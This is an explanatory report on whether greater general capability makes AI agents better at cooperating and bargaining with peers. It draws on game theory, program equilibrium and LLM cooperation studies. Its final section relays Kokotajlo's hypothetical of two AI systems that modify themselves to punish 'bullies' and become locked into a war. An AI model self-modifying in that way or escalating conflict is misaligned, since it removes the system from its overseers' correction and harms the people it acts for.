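# Does greater intelligence make an AI system better at dealing with its peers?

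## What the question means and how it is measured

Software that acts for one person increasingly has to deal with software that acts for another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey that proposed cooperation as a research field for AI, gives the example of a self-driving car that has to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car may make room, but only if the first will keep moving across and not stay in that lane. Neither car can command the other, and each has its own passenger to transport. Two AI assistants negotiating a price are in much the same position.

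This report examines the claim that, of any two AI systems placed among the same peers, the one with more general capability always deals with them better. "Intelligence" here means general capability, or how well a system does across many kinds of task. Researchers estimate it from benchmark averages, ratings or a model's place in its developer's range. A peer is another agent of roughly similar capability that is not under the system's command, so the question does not cover an AI system directing its own helpers.

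"Comes out ahead" is ambiguous, and the claim splits into three questions:

1. Does more general capability raise individual success, meaning what an agent gains for itself or for the person it represents?
2. Does it raise group success, meaning what all the agents in the interaction gain together?
3. Does it raise cooperative disposition, meaning how readily an agent helps others or keeps agreements when it is able to?

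The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. A seller who insists on the highest possible price may earn more on each sale but lose deals that both sides would have liked. An agent may be eager to help but misread what its partner needs.

One sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that greater intelligence necessarily makes an AI system better at dealing with its peers. It must show an agent that really is more capable than another doing worse with the same peers, and not just through bad luck. Even if the claim is refuted, greater intelligence could still be strongly associated with dealing better with peers, just as height helps predict weight even though some tall people weigh less than shorter ones.

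### Intelligence as an average

Part of the answer depends on how one defines intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through a large collection of definitions, most of them by psychologists, and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as a formula. An agent π acts in an environment μ and receives observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale that never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of those values:

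$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within that limit. K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count the most.

Nothing in the formula keeps other agents out. An environment can contain a rival bidder or a teammate, so success with peers counts towards the score. One might conclude that intelligence includes social skill by definition and that the claim is therefore true. That does not follow, because an average can be high while one of its terms is low. Suppose there are only three settings, equally weighted, and the third is the social one:

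| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 (social) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Agent A is more intelligent than agent B but earns half as much as B among other agents. A remains the more intelligent under any weighting that gives the social setting less than half of the total weight.

In Legg and Hutter's example, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low overall score because it does extremely well at chess but badly at everything else. A crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher because it picks up simple regularities in many environments, even though it would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue.

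The weights weaken the claim further. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, point out that an environment generated at random from such a definition will almost never contain any social behaviour. Other intelligent agents usually take a long program to describe, and long programs get tiny weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the "wide range of environments" but rejects the argument behind the weights, Occam's razor (the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data). Without that argument, somebody has to choose other weights, and that choice determines how much social settings count towards "intelligence".

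Even the highest possible score would not show that an agent deals well with peers like itself. In theory, an agent called AIXI, which always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, has the highest score the formula allows. But no computer can run AIXI, and the formula covers only environments that a computer can simulate, so it generally excludes settings that contain a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses a version of this difficulty known as the grain-of-truth problem. An agent that learns by weighing hypotheses needs the true situation to be among them, and situations containing agents like itself normally are not. The paper's solutions extend the theory to these situations by relying on oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions no ordinary program can.

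Legg and Hutter also accept that an intelligent agent will sometimes fail where a less intelligent one succeeds. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note until the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. A player who hadn't been intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say "No" and live. On their account, an intelligent agent chooses the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows, so one unlucky game proves little compared with a repeatable shortfall.

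### Is social ability a separate thing?

Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for a century. In 1920 Edward Thorndike proposed that social intelligence, the ability to understand and manage other people and "to act wisely in human relations", is separate from abstract intelligence. If he was right, a person can have much of one and little of the other. Charles Spearman had already found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which he explained by a single general factor, g. If social skill draws on g, it should rise with other mental abilities.

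Legg and Hutter note that the two views can be combined by placing g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it. Neither view supports the word "necessarily" in the claim, since a positive correlation allows many exceptions. We also can't safely assume that a correlation found in people holds for machines. Legg and Hutter warn that a program made of separate routines for each type of IQ test question could score respectably yet be nearly useless outside the test.

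Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo tried to define social intelligence for any kind of agent, as performance in a range of environments while interacting with other agents. The score therefore depends on who the other agents are and whether they are allies or rivals. Lions, they remark, are well prepared to predict a zebra's movements but may do less well with other prey. The definition also separates success from cooperative disposition. On their account, an agent that is generous and open but gains little reward is sociable but not socially intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't measure disposition either. It counts the rewards an agent collects, so helping others raises the score only when it brings the agent more reward.

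*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a practical problem with this relativity. Doing well among agents as simple as sea sponges shows nothing about social intelligence, so a tester has to know how intelligent the other agents are before the result means anything, and finding that out also requires a test. One proposed solution is to start with very simple agents, let them interact, keep those that earn more rewards and repeat, so that each generation faces a more demanding society than the last. The idea is that intelligence shows among agents of similar intelligence, which is close to the notion of a peer. An earlier test without other agents had given people about the same scores as fairly simple learning programs, and the missing social element was one suspected reason.

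### Two games

Much of the evidence comes from two small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if both defect, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. A situation like this, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if none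 cooperates, is called a social dilemma. Repeated play can change the calculation, under conditions described by the theory of repeated games.

The public goods game extends the same dilemma to a group. Four players have 100 points each and decide how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and shares it equally among all four. If everyone gives everything, the pool of 400 becomes 800 and each player ends with 200. If nobody gives, each keeps 100. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pool of 300 becomes 600 and each player receives 150. The three givers end with 150, and the free-rider, who also kept the original 100, ends with 250. Each point in the pool returns only half a point to the player who contributed it. Giving nothing is therefore the best choice for each player whatever the others do, and the Nash equilibrium is an empty pool.

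In both games, an agent can do better for itself while the group does worse. The lone free-rider gets the best individual result available, but the group's total falls from 800 to 700. That agent therefore ranks first if a study records each player's earnings, but the outcome counts as a loss if the study records group totals.

Dafoe and colleagues arrange games on a scale from pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps all, through mixed motives to pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In pure conflict, the players cannot do better as a group. Many of AI's most famous victories, in chess, go and two-player poker, were in games of pure conflict, so they bear on individual success and hardly at all on the other two questions.

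### What cooperation takes

Dafoe and colleagues divide cooperative capability into four components. The first is understanding, which covers the consequences of actions and other agents' behaviour, beliefs and preferences. In their example, one researcher is happy to work on either of two problems as long as a colleague works on it too, but the colleague prefers one of them. If the first researcher does not know this preference, the two may choose different problems and both end up worse off.

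Communication matters when players understand the payoffs but still can't tell from them what to do. For example, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who tries it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both Nash equilibria. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, they can reach the better equilibrium.

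Neither component solves the prisoner's dilemma, where both players already know everything relevant and can talk freely but aren't bound by what they say. Commitment, a binding and visible restriction on what an agent will do later, helps there. Suppose one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The remaining component is institutions, the rules and norms that shape behaviour across a population, from the convention of driving on one side of the road to courts that enforce contracts.

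General capability could plausibly improve understanding and communication. Commitment is different because a promise needs something to make it binding, such as a contract, a reputation or hardware that others can inspect. An agent may know exactly which commitment would solve its problem but have no way to make it. Dafoe and colleagues therefore count properties of hardware and institutions as cooperative capabilities, alongside agents' cognitive skills. They use "social intelligence" to mean the ability of groups to cooperate on the problems they face, whereas Thorndike used it to mean a trait of a single person.

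### Who improves, and who meets whom

A capability gap is a difference in general capability between the agents in one interaction, and it should be distinguished from a rise in capability that all of them share. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 300 for a machine and the seller would accept anything from 200. The surplus, the total gain that a deal makes possible, is 100. Two equally skilled bargainers might settle at 250. If only the buyer gets a better bargaining agent, the price might drop to 230. If the seller then gets the same agent, the price returns to 250, and neither has gained an advantage over the other. Each still had a reason to upgrade, because having the worse agent would have cost them 20.

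Both agents can still end up better off if both become more intelligent. They might find a delivery date that suits both sides, raising the surplus from 100 to 120 and each party's share from 50 to 60. The group does better, though neither party gains on the other. We therefore cannot infer what happens when every agent gets stronger from evidence that a stronger agent beats a weaker one, or vice versa.

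Experiments reflect this distinction in how they match agents. In self-play, all agents run on the same model, while in mixed play, agents running on different models meet. The choice can reverse how two models rank. If model X always defects in the prisoner's dilemma and model Y always cooperates, two copies of X earn 1 each in self-play and two copies of Y earn 3 each, so Y looks better. In mixed play, X earns 5 and Y earns 0, so X looks better.

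Self-play can test whether a group does better when all its members become more capable, by comparing the total score of copies of a weaker model with that of copies of a stronger one. It cannot show whether a smarter agent gains at the expense of others. In a game where all players have the same role, the average copy's score is the group's total divided by the number of players, so it doesn't measure individual success separately from group success. Only mixed play, in which different models play together, can show the effect of a capability gap, and its results hold for the particular opponents in the pool. Mixed play can also measure how well a group of different models does as a whole.

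Cooperative disposition is harder to measure with either design. A tester can count cooperative choices, but an agent that fails to help may have been unwilling or merely unable. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies collaboration in which agents lose nothing by helping, which removes the ordinary motive for holding back. It uses self-play, with ten agents running on the same model for 20 rounds, and repeats this five times for each of eight models. Its measure of general capability is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The correlation between rating and group performance was 0.16. With only eight models, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with no relation, a strong positive one or a fairly strong negative one. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that more capable models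 necessarily perform better in groups than against the claim that they tend to.

A study's findings can also depend on the range of models it tests. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, largely failed to coordinate on a task with feedback to the group, while its 70B version and three other more capable models succeeded at similar rates. A study that tests only strong models can miss such a difference, because all of them may already be capable enough for the task.

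Disposition is usually measured by a cooperation rate, the share of choices in which a model cooperates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) computed such rates for 25 models over ten games and several opponent conditions. Its title contrasts a capability, competitive rationality, with a disposition, cooperation. But a cooperation rate from one set-up may not carry over to another. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which does not change a game's equilibria. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate stayed between 37% and 45%, while GPT-5.4 Nano's rose from 44% at the smallest scale to 68% at five times the base payoffs. For Grok 4.20 prompted in English, the highest and lowest rates across the ten scales were 85.5 percentage points apart, so it is hard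 to describe that model's disposition without naming the stakes and the language.

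## Theory: when better reasoners cooperate and when they do not

Game theory can model players who never make reasoning mistakes, so it offers a clean test of whether better reasoning must help. It does not help the pair in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason correctly both defect and score 1 each, while two who cooperated out of habit would score 3 each.

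Neither flawless player has made an error. The loss is to the pair as a whole, so the example is relevant to group rather than individual success.

### A known last round

Repeating the game lets a player punish a defection in a later round, but two flawless reasoners will still defect every time if they know how many rounds they will play and each wants the highest total for itself. Suppose they play ten rounds. Round 10 has no later round in which to punish anyone, so both defect, as they would in a single game. In round 9, both know that round 10 will bring defection whatever they do now, so neither gains by cooperating and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Each player ends with 10 points, when ten rounds of cooperation would have given each of them 30. This argument is called backward induction, and it applies to any known number of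 rounds.

The idea is older than game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose corn ripens later expects no help once his neighbour's harvest is in. So he doesn't help today, his neighbour doesn't help tomorrow, and both lose their harvests.

Backward induction requires both players to be rational and this to be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Some philosophers doubt that this is enough. They ask what a player would expect in round 9 after eight rounds of cooperation, a history that the argument rules out. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends the induction by reading its assumptions as claims about what the players would think if such a history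 did occur. It adds that little follows for ordinary, imperfect players.

The length of the game must also be common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from this assumption makes cooperation possible.

### No fixed end

Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that another round follows. No round is known to be the last, so backward induction has nowhere to start. Consider a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. If both players use it, each gets 3 in every round, and the expected total is

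$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of

$$5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives

$$3 \geq 5(1-\delta) + \delta = 5 - 4\delta, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \geq \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

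Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not change the comparison, because the future looks the same from every round. A player would also want to carry out the threat, because once somebody has defected, both players expect defection from then on, and the best reply to defection is to defect.

If δ is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Each player then earns 30 by cooperating throughout, or 14 by defecting from the first round. So the same flawless reasoners, in games of about the same length, can earn 30 each or 10 each, depending on whether they know which round is the last.

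They can earn 30, but nothing guarantees it. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium whatever δ is, because if one player always defects, the other can do no better than always defect too. There are many other equilibria. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states the folk theorem for two players in an endlessly repeated game. The equilibrium payoffs include every feasible pair of averages that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. Suppose the first player always cooperates and the second alternates between cooperating and defecting. The first averages 1.5 points a round and the second 4. This is also an equilibrium if the future matters enough, because the first player would get only 1 a round if the arrangement broke down.

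An agent that had worked out all these equilibria would still have to guess which one its partner was playing. Better reasoning can help both players see that cooperation is possible, but it is not enough to single out cooperation from the other equilibria.

### Machines that cannot count to the end

Real players cannot consider every strategy. Neyman remarks that writing down the number of strategies in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), he showed that limiting the complexity of the players' strategies can make cooperation possible, even when both players know which round is last and care only about their own total payoffs.

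His players are finite automata, a very simple model of a computer. An automaton has a fixed number of states and starts in one of them. Each state prescribes an action, and the other player's move determines the next state. Always defecting takes one state, while grim trigger takes two, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

Counting takes more. To cooperate for nine rounds against a partner who also cooperates and then defect in the tenth, a machine needs ten states. With fewer, it must return to an earlier cooperating state before round 10, and from there it goes round in a loop and never defects. It can still defect sooner, but against grim trigger this brings no gain:

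| First defection | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Never | 30 |
| Round 8 | 21 + 5 + 2 = 28 |
| Round 9 | 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 |
| Round 10 | 27 + 5 = 32 |

If both machines have at most nine states, neither can do better than 30, so a pair of grim triggers is an equilibrium. If one machine gets a tenth state, the pair is no longer an equilibrium, because that machine can earn 32 if its partner doesn't change, while the partner's total falls to 27. If both players have unlimited machines, backward induction applies again and each gets 10. A capability gap thus helps the stronger machine against an unchanged partner, but a large enough increase for both leaves both worse off.

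Neyman's theorem also applies to machines with enough states to count the rounds, and even to machines with far more states than rounds. For any whole number k, in a long enough game of T rounds, if both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of full cooperation. Roughly, the equilibrium strategies make each player follow a complicated pattern of moves, which takes up memory it could otherwise use for counting. Once the number of states is exponential in T, the equilibria are the same as in the game without memory limits, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect in every round.

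The general version of the theorem, in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, requires a limit on only one player, whose machine must grow more slowly than exponentially in the number of rounds. A very capable agent may therefore be able to sustain cooperation with a limited partner, but lose that possibility when the partner becomes equally capable. The theorem shows only that cooperation is an equilibrium, not that it will occur, because two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium at every size.

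The capability gap has a different effect in games of pure conflict, such as matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Neyman reports a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath about machines of different sizes playing this game repeatedly. A machine exponentially larger than its opponent can eventually win every round. If its advantage is smaller than that, the smaller machine can hold it to a roughly even score by repeating a long random sequence that the larger one cannot learn. More capability never hurts in this setting, but a moderate lead brings almost no benefit in the long run.

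### Doubt about the other player

Another way to avoid backward induction is to leave the players' reasoning intact but weaken what they know about each other. Suppose Column is a flawless reasoner and knows for certain that Row can play only Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In a ten-round game, Column's best plan is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which gives Column a payoff of 32 and Row 27. If Row is also a flawless reasoner, and this is common knowledge, both players get 10. Row therefore does worse as a flawless reasoner than as a simple program, even though its partner is the same.

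Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that Column does not need to be certain. A small probability that Row can play only Tit for Tat is enough if the game is long. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If Row ever departs from Tit for Tat, Column knows that Row is an ordinary rational player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game.
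2. A rational Row therefore has a reputation to lose. While many rounds remain, keeping it is worth more than the one-time gain from defecting, so Row imitates Tit for Tat.
3. Column expects this. Defecting against someone who plays Tit for Tat, sincerely or not, brings retaliation in the next round, so Column mostly does better by cooperating.

The proof shows that, with the payoffs used here and a probability q that Row really is a Tit for Tat player, a rational Row imitates Tit for Tat as long as more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. If q is 10%, that threshold is 62 rounds, so in a thousand-round game Row imitates Tit for Tat for at least the first 938. The total number of rounds in which either player defects has a similar upper limit, which does not depend on the game's length. In a ten-round game, a q of 10% is too small for the proof to guarantee any imitation, though Kreps and colleagues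 note that their bounds are loose.

Even if Column knows that Row is rational, the two can still cooperate if Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then keeps imitating a Tit for Tat player in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column plays along because Column benefits too. Kreps and colleagues extend this argument to further layers of knowledge about knowledge. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as the players do not have common knowledge that Row is not a Tit for Tat player.

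The outcome depends on the kind of doubt players have about each other. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who each suspect that the other may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner. Long cooperation is then possible but not assured, because each player must also expect the other to cooperate. If only one player has this suspicion, both defect throughout. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in an experiment and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

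In the reputation model, a rational Row does well by imitating a simpler player. That takes planning, so the model does not imply that stupidity is an advantage. Cooperation would be at risk if more capable agents also understood each other perfectly, because they would lose the uncertainty that made it rational.

### Programs that read each other

Transparency can also support cooperation. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium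 even though the game lasts a single round, with no later chance to punish defection.

Tennenholtz then proved a one-round counterpart of the folk theorem. Programs can support in equilibrium any outcome that the players' strategies, including randomised ones, can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. As in the folk theorem, these outcomes are not all cooperative, and two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

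The result assumes that the players fix their programs beforehand in an agreed language and that each program reads the code the other actually runs. These assumptions mean that the players can make commitments. The programs need hardly any intelligence, since comparing two texts is among the easiest things a computer does. This simplicity also makes the arrangement fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a trivial change to one copy, such as an added comment, is enough to make the other defect.

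An obvious improvement is to respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. But if each program simulates the other, the simulations nest forever and neither program finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by having a program cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, which ends the chain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* widens the range of outcomes that such programs can support. It also proves that they cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they have access to shared random numbers.

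*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead of simulation. Its program FairBot searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's.

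1. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Here the opponent is FairBot too, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P".
2. A result in logic called Löb's theorem states that whenever such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P itself.
3. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The argument also works for two versions of FairBot written in different programming languages, and even for many pairs that use different formal systems. No program can exploit FairBot if the formal system proves only true statements, because FairBot then never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same derivation to show that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium. Against FairBot, a program that defects gets no more than 1 and one that provably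 cooperates gets 3, so neither player gains by replacing FairBot with another program.

In this setting, a lack of ability can block cooperation. A practical FairBot would search only for proofs up to some maximum length. Barasz and colleagues note that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. If either program's limit is too low, it fails to find a proof that the other will cooperate, so it defects. The other then can't prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects too. Cooperation therefore depends on the weaker program's limit. A longer search can make cooperation possible between FairBots, whereas extra memory could destroy it between the two machines in Neyman's game.

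However, the ability to prove what an opponent will do does not by itself make a program cooperate. Suppose the rule were reversed, so that a program defected if it could prove that its opponent would defect and cooperated otherwise. By Löb's theorem, two copies of this program would prove that they both defect, and so they would defect. They have the same ability as the original pair, but their designers told them to look for a proof of defection instead of cooperation.

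Barasz and colleagues prefer a less generous program than FairBot, because FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally and so gives up 2 points. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. PrudentBot reads its opponents better than FairBot does and earns more against an unconditional cooperator, getting 5 points by defecting, but the pair's total drops from 6 to 5. Barasz and colleagues defend this defection with the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker but doesn't, so it is technically "cooperating", yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

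Barasz and colleagues also prove that no program can do best against every opponent. For any program X, one can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Even a simpler program will do better than X against that opponent, however capable X is. This limits what intelligence can achieve among agents that inspect each other, although Barasz and colleagues do not expect such opponents to arise naturally.

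They prove that mutual cooperation is possible in a single round. They answer "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will achieve it. Perfectly reliable exchange of source code is an artificial assumption, and the proofs might take too long to find in practice.

### Players who reason alike

Capable agents might cooperate without reading each other's code, just because they think in the same way. If two flawless reasoners face the same problem, they will reach the same conclusion. Either both cooperate and each gets 3, or both defect and each gets 1, so both should cooperate. Barasz and colleagues trace this argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and repeat J. V. Howard's comparison with two good students who do the same sum and must get the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called this "superrationality" and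 held that knowing the other player has similar mental abilities is enough to justify it.

The objection is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Causal decision theory takes this position because it evaluates an act by its effects. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what a player should expect upon learning that it has chosen that act, so the similarity between the players matters.

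Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. On the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%, so the other player need not be a perfect copy. On the causal calculation, the other player cooperates with some probability r that does not depend on one's own choice. Cooperating is then worth 3r and defecting is worth 4r + 1, which is always more.

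The philosopher David Lewis connected this dispute to Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box holds either a million or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that each prisoner is in the same position as the player, with the other prisoner serving as the predictor, and that even a poor replica may have some predictive value. With a million and a thousand at stake, the evidential calculation favours cooperation once p, the probability that the two prisoners choose alike, exceeds 50.05%, so a very rough resemblance between them would be enough. Lewis himself thought it rational to take the thousand. The Stanford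 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each position still has committed defenders, despite increasingly sophisticated logical work on the puzzle.

The economist Ken Binmore, quoted by Barasz and colleagues, warned that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who do not reason as it does. Otherwise it resembles the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play would have won if the others had played correctly. Two systems with equal benchmark scores may reason quite differently about a dilemma, so similar capability is weaker evidence that they will choose alike than being copies would be. Even copies that expect to choose alike may end up with a bad outcome, because they may all defect.

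Two perfect causal reasoners get 1 point each when they meet, while two perfect evidential reasoners who know that they are alike get 3 each. Each pair reasons correctly by its own standard. The causal theorist can admit that the evidential pair scores higher and still maintain that each of its members passed up 2 more points. Greater intelligence would help an agent carry out either calculation, but it is not clear that it would help the agent decide which one to use.

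### From possibility to frequency

The case of Row and Column shows that better reasoning does not necessarily earn an agent more. Row earned 27 as a simple program and 10 as a flawless reasoner, and Column was equally able both times. The example depends on Column knowing what kind of player Row is. If Column's strategy had been fixed in advance, extra ability could not have lowered the best result open to Row, because a larger machine can do everything that a smaller one can. So greater ability hurts an agent that uses it well only when others change their behaviour because they know or expect the agent to be more capable.

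We can't prove how often that happens among real agents, because it depends on facts that theorists assume in their models, such as whether the agents know when their dealings will end, whether they can check each other's code, and how sure each is of the other's reasoning. Even if we knew all of these facts, there would usually be several equilibria, and we would have to observe which one the agents reach.

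## Theory: why the cleverer party can lose a bargain

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Bargaining adds another difficulty because several deals may be better for both parties than no deal, but each party prefers a different one. Reasoning well is not enough for a party to get the deal it prefers, because the outcome also depends on what each party can commit to, how long it can wait, what it would have without a deal, and what the other side knows about it.

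### Gaining by being unable to yield

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight towards each other. Each can yield by swerving or hold firm by driving on. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other yields | Other holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Hold firm | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver yields, holding firm scores 5 and yielding scores 3. If the other driver holds firm, yielding scores 1 and holding firm scores 0. One driver yielding while the other holds firm is therefore an equilibrium, and each would rather be the one who holds firm. In another equilibrium, each driver yields with probability 1/3. If two flawless reasoners play this way, they crash in four games out of nine.

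Now suppose one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. That driver can no longer yield, so the other gets 1 by yielding and 0 by holding firm. The other yields, and the driver without a wheel gets 5.

The economist Thomas Schelling made such cases central to his theory of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a party can gain power over another by giving up some of its own options, as long as the other party can see this. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he just says this is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, and a seller who would rather take $16,000 than not sell has to accept.

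None of this takes much intelligence. Suppose an agent that predicts its opponent perfectly and always chooses the best reply plays Chicken against a crude machine that can only hold firm. The predictor foresees what the machine will do, so it yields and gets 1, while the machine gets 5. Yielding was still its best reply, since holding firm would have earned it 0. The predictor does badly because whoever built the machine could rely on it to see the danger and avoid it. Committing to hold firm would be pointless against an opponent that couldn't recognize the commitment.

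The machine's advantage depends on whom it meets, because two machines always crash and get 0 each. Suppose a share s of all agents are machines that cannot yield. The rest are flexible and yield to machines. When two flexible agents meet, they toss a coin to decide who yields, so each averages 3. A machine then earns 5(1 − s) on average and a flexible agent earns s + 3(1 − s). The machine does better only if s is below two thirds. At two thirds, both kinds average 1.67, whereas a population of only flexible agents would average 3.

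### Racing to commit

If the first agent to commit wins, each has a reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can go wrong among agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. An agent is first if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment, so two agents can both be first, like two drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment and can no longer avoid a crash.

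In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies, but they adopt different definitions of bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could possibly get. When the two systems meet many years later, they are locked into a war.

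These two standards of fairness can lead to very different divisions. Two agents have to divide 100 hours on a computer, and agent B can use at most 50 of them. The Nash solution gives each agent 50 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If A has committed itself to fight for 67 hours and B for 50, their demands add up to 117, more than the 100 available, and they fight. Both standards are reasonable, and the agents would have avoided the fight if they had adopted the same one.

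Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may not avoid this problem even if they see it coming. They would weigh the benefit of further thought against the benefit of committing early, so they might commit before they are as wise as they will later become. Each gains by committing sooner, even though all of them would gain if everybody waited and learned more. He is not certain that this is a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

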